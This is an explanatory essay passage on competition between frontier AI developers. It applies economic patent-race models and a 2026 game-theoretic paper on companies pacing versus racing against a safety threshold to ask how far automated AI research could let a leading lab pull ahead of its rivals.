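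Whether such a rule would help the leader depends on what it limits. Suppose everyone now works at four times the old pace, and the leader is ahead by what would have taken 12 months at the old pace. Its rivals need three months to reach its current level. A law that forced everyone back to the old pace would leave the capability gap unchanged but lengthen the time lead to a year. A law that capped how capable a model may be would let the followers catch up while the leader waited. Either law could keep out new companies if compliance were expensive. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that it will not slow down alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators. This is understandable, because a leader that did so would give up its lead.

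### Economic models of research races

Economists have studied such races since around 1980, mostly as contests for a patent. In *Preemption, leapfrogging and competition in patent races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole asked when a race stays competitive and when it becomes a monopoly. They found that a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can sometimes drive its rivals out at once.

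In a hypothetical race, two companies compete for a patent worth $10 billion. Each has about 20 months of costly work left, but one is a week ahead. Each can see what the other is doing and can speed up by spending more. If the follower speeds up, the leader does the same and still finishes first. The follower can predict this, so it gives up. The leader can then slow down to a cheaper pace, and the patent arrives later than it would have in a close race.

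The result depends on the follower being unable to leapfrog, or jump straight into first place. Fudenberg and his co-authors described two situations in which it can, which makes staying in the race worthwhile. If the research has several stages and luck plays a part in each, a follower may finish the next stage first. If firms see each other's spending only after a delay, a follower can secretly increase its effort and get ahead before the leader reacts.

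Later models let the gap rise and fall. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try hardest when they are close together. A lead therefore tends to grow once it is large enough to discourage the follower. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (1993), Christopher Budd, Harris and Vickers found that the gap tends to move towards whatever size gives the two firms the highest combined profit. The gap tends to widen if one dominant firm earns more than two equal firms that have to cut prices to win customers from each other.

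Frontier AI differs from a patent race in ways that help the follower. A patent race has one prize, whereas the second-best AI developer still earns billions of dollars, so it has no reason to give up when it falls a few weeks behind. Investors have kept funding developers that were much further behind. New kinds of model, such as reasoning models, also give followers repeated chances to overtake the leader.

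Keeping automated researchers private helps the leader, because rivals can no longer count on matching its pace by spending more. A follower might buy $100 billion worth of chips and still have only its own weaker models to run on them. The discouragement that Harris and Vickers described could then return even though the second prize is large, since investors may stop funding a follower that cannot catch up by spending more. Nothing like this had happened to OpenAI or Anthropic by December 2026.

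Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model what happens when AI takes over part of every company's research. Each successful innovator has a monopoly until the next innovation displaces it. Companies choose between small, safe improvements and radical ones, which are more profitable but more likely to fail. AI makes radical improvements easier to find, so at first companies attempt more of them. But AI also speeds up their competitors, which shortens each monopoly. Under some conditions, this pushes companies back towards small improvements once automation passes a certain point.

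If rivals produce, on average, one innovation a year that displaces the leader, the leader can expect to stay ahead for 12 months. If automation makes rivals four times as fast, the leader can expect to stay ahead for only three months. Automation thus strengthens competitive smoothing. This result assumes that every company automates the same share of research tasks and that new companies are free to enter. If only one company had automated researchers, its rivals would still need 12 months on average to displace it, while it would innovate four times as fast. Automation could then lengthen its lead.

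### A race with hidden progress

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) examines when two profit-seeking AI companies would slow down without government orders. Each company chooses a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, the fastest it can go. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced company's capability is above the threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, a company earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

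In the model, two companies either race, always going at full speed, or pace. Under pacing, companies that are level on the threshold advance only as fast as safety does, and a company that is ahead may wait for the other to catch up. A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that sums up how dangerous it is to race from the threshold.

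If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), pacing cannot last, because each company gains by racing whatever the other does. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium in the basic model, because a company would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival always raced. Between the two values, both racing and pacing are possible, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects of the other. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.

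So far each company can see the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, *L*. A new model stays hidden inside the company for that long, and only then earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival. A company that has agreed to pace can now race in secret for the length of the lag. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheat has a lead of

*L*(1 − *g*)

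With a lag of six months and *g* at one half, the lead is three months of progress at full speed. The lead lasts because both companies go equally fast from then on. A longer lag means a larger lead, which makes cheating more tempting. If the hazard is in the middle range and never gets too high, pacing survives only while the lag is shorter than some critical length. If the effective hazard is above the range, pacing can survive any lag.

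Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to show their internal progress before deployment, for instance by admitting an evaluator such as METR. Rivals would then learn sooner that the leader has a better model and that they need to hurry. But they would not be able to use that model any sooner, so they would still have to work without the leader's automated researchers.

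In the paper, both companies have the same top speed, and becoming more capable does not make a company faster. These assumptions make the lead look smaller than the one predicted in the escape argument. Suppose instead that a company with automated researchers can go at speed 4. In a six-month lag it would gain 6 × (4 − 0.5), or 21 months of full-speed progress rather than three. After the rival found out, the gap would keep growing by three months of full-speed progress every month until the rival automated its own research.

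In the model, research has no direct cost and the lag has a fixed length. A real leader chooses its own lag, and loses sales if it chooses a longer one. It loses few sales when its older products are still the best on the market, so a leader that is already well ahead can accept the long lag that would put it further ahead.

### What competition can bound

Competition can keep the leader's head start short, because investors and suppliers give the follower most of what it needs to stay close. It can shorten the deployment lag when a rival's product is nearly as good as the leader's. It can limit the leader's advantage in chips, but less reliably, because a leader with better AI can pay more for each chip.

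None of this limits how much the leader's systems improve during a short lead. In the earlier model, the leader has a three-month head start, rivals speed up a month after it does, and effective compute had been growing tenfold a year. If automation makes research 1.7 times as fast, the leader ends up with about twice its rivals' effective compute. At 32 times as fast, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for full automation, it has about 680 times as much, although its time lead is only about one month. The maximum speed-up depends on how well extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, which competition does not determine.

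The market also reacts no faster when research is automated. Investors saw Anthropic's third-quarter results in early November, and SpaceX has to give 90 days' notice before it takes its chips back. At four times the old pace, the leader makes a year's worth of progress during that notice period, and at 32 times the old pace it makes about eight years' worth.
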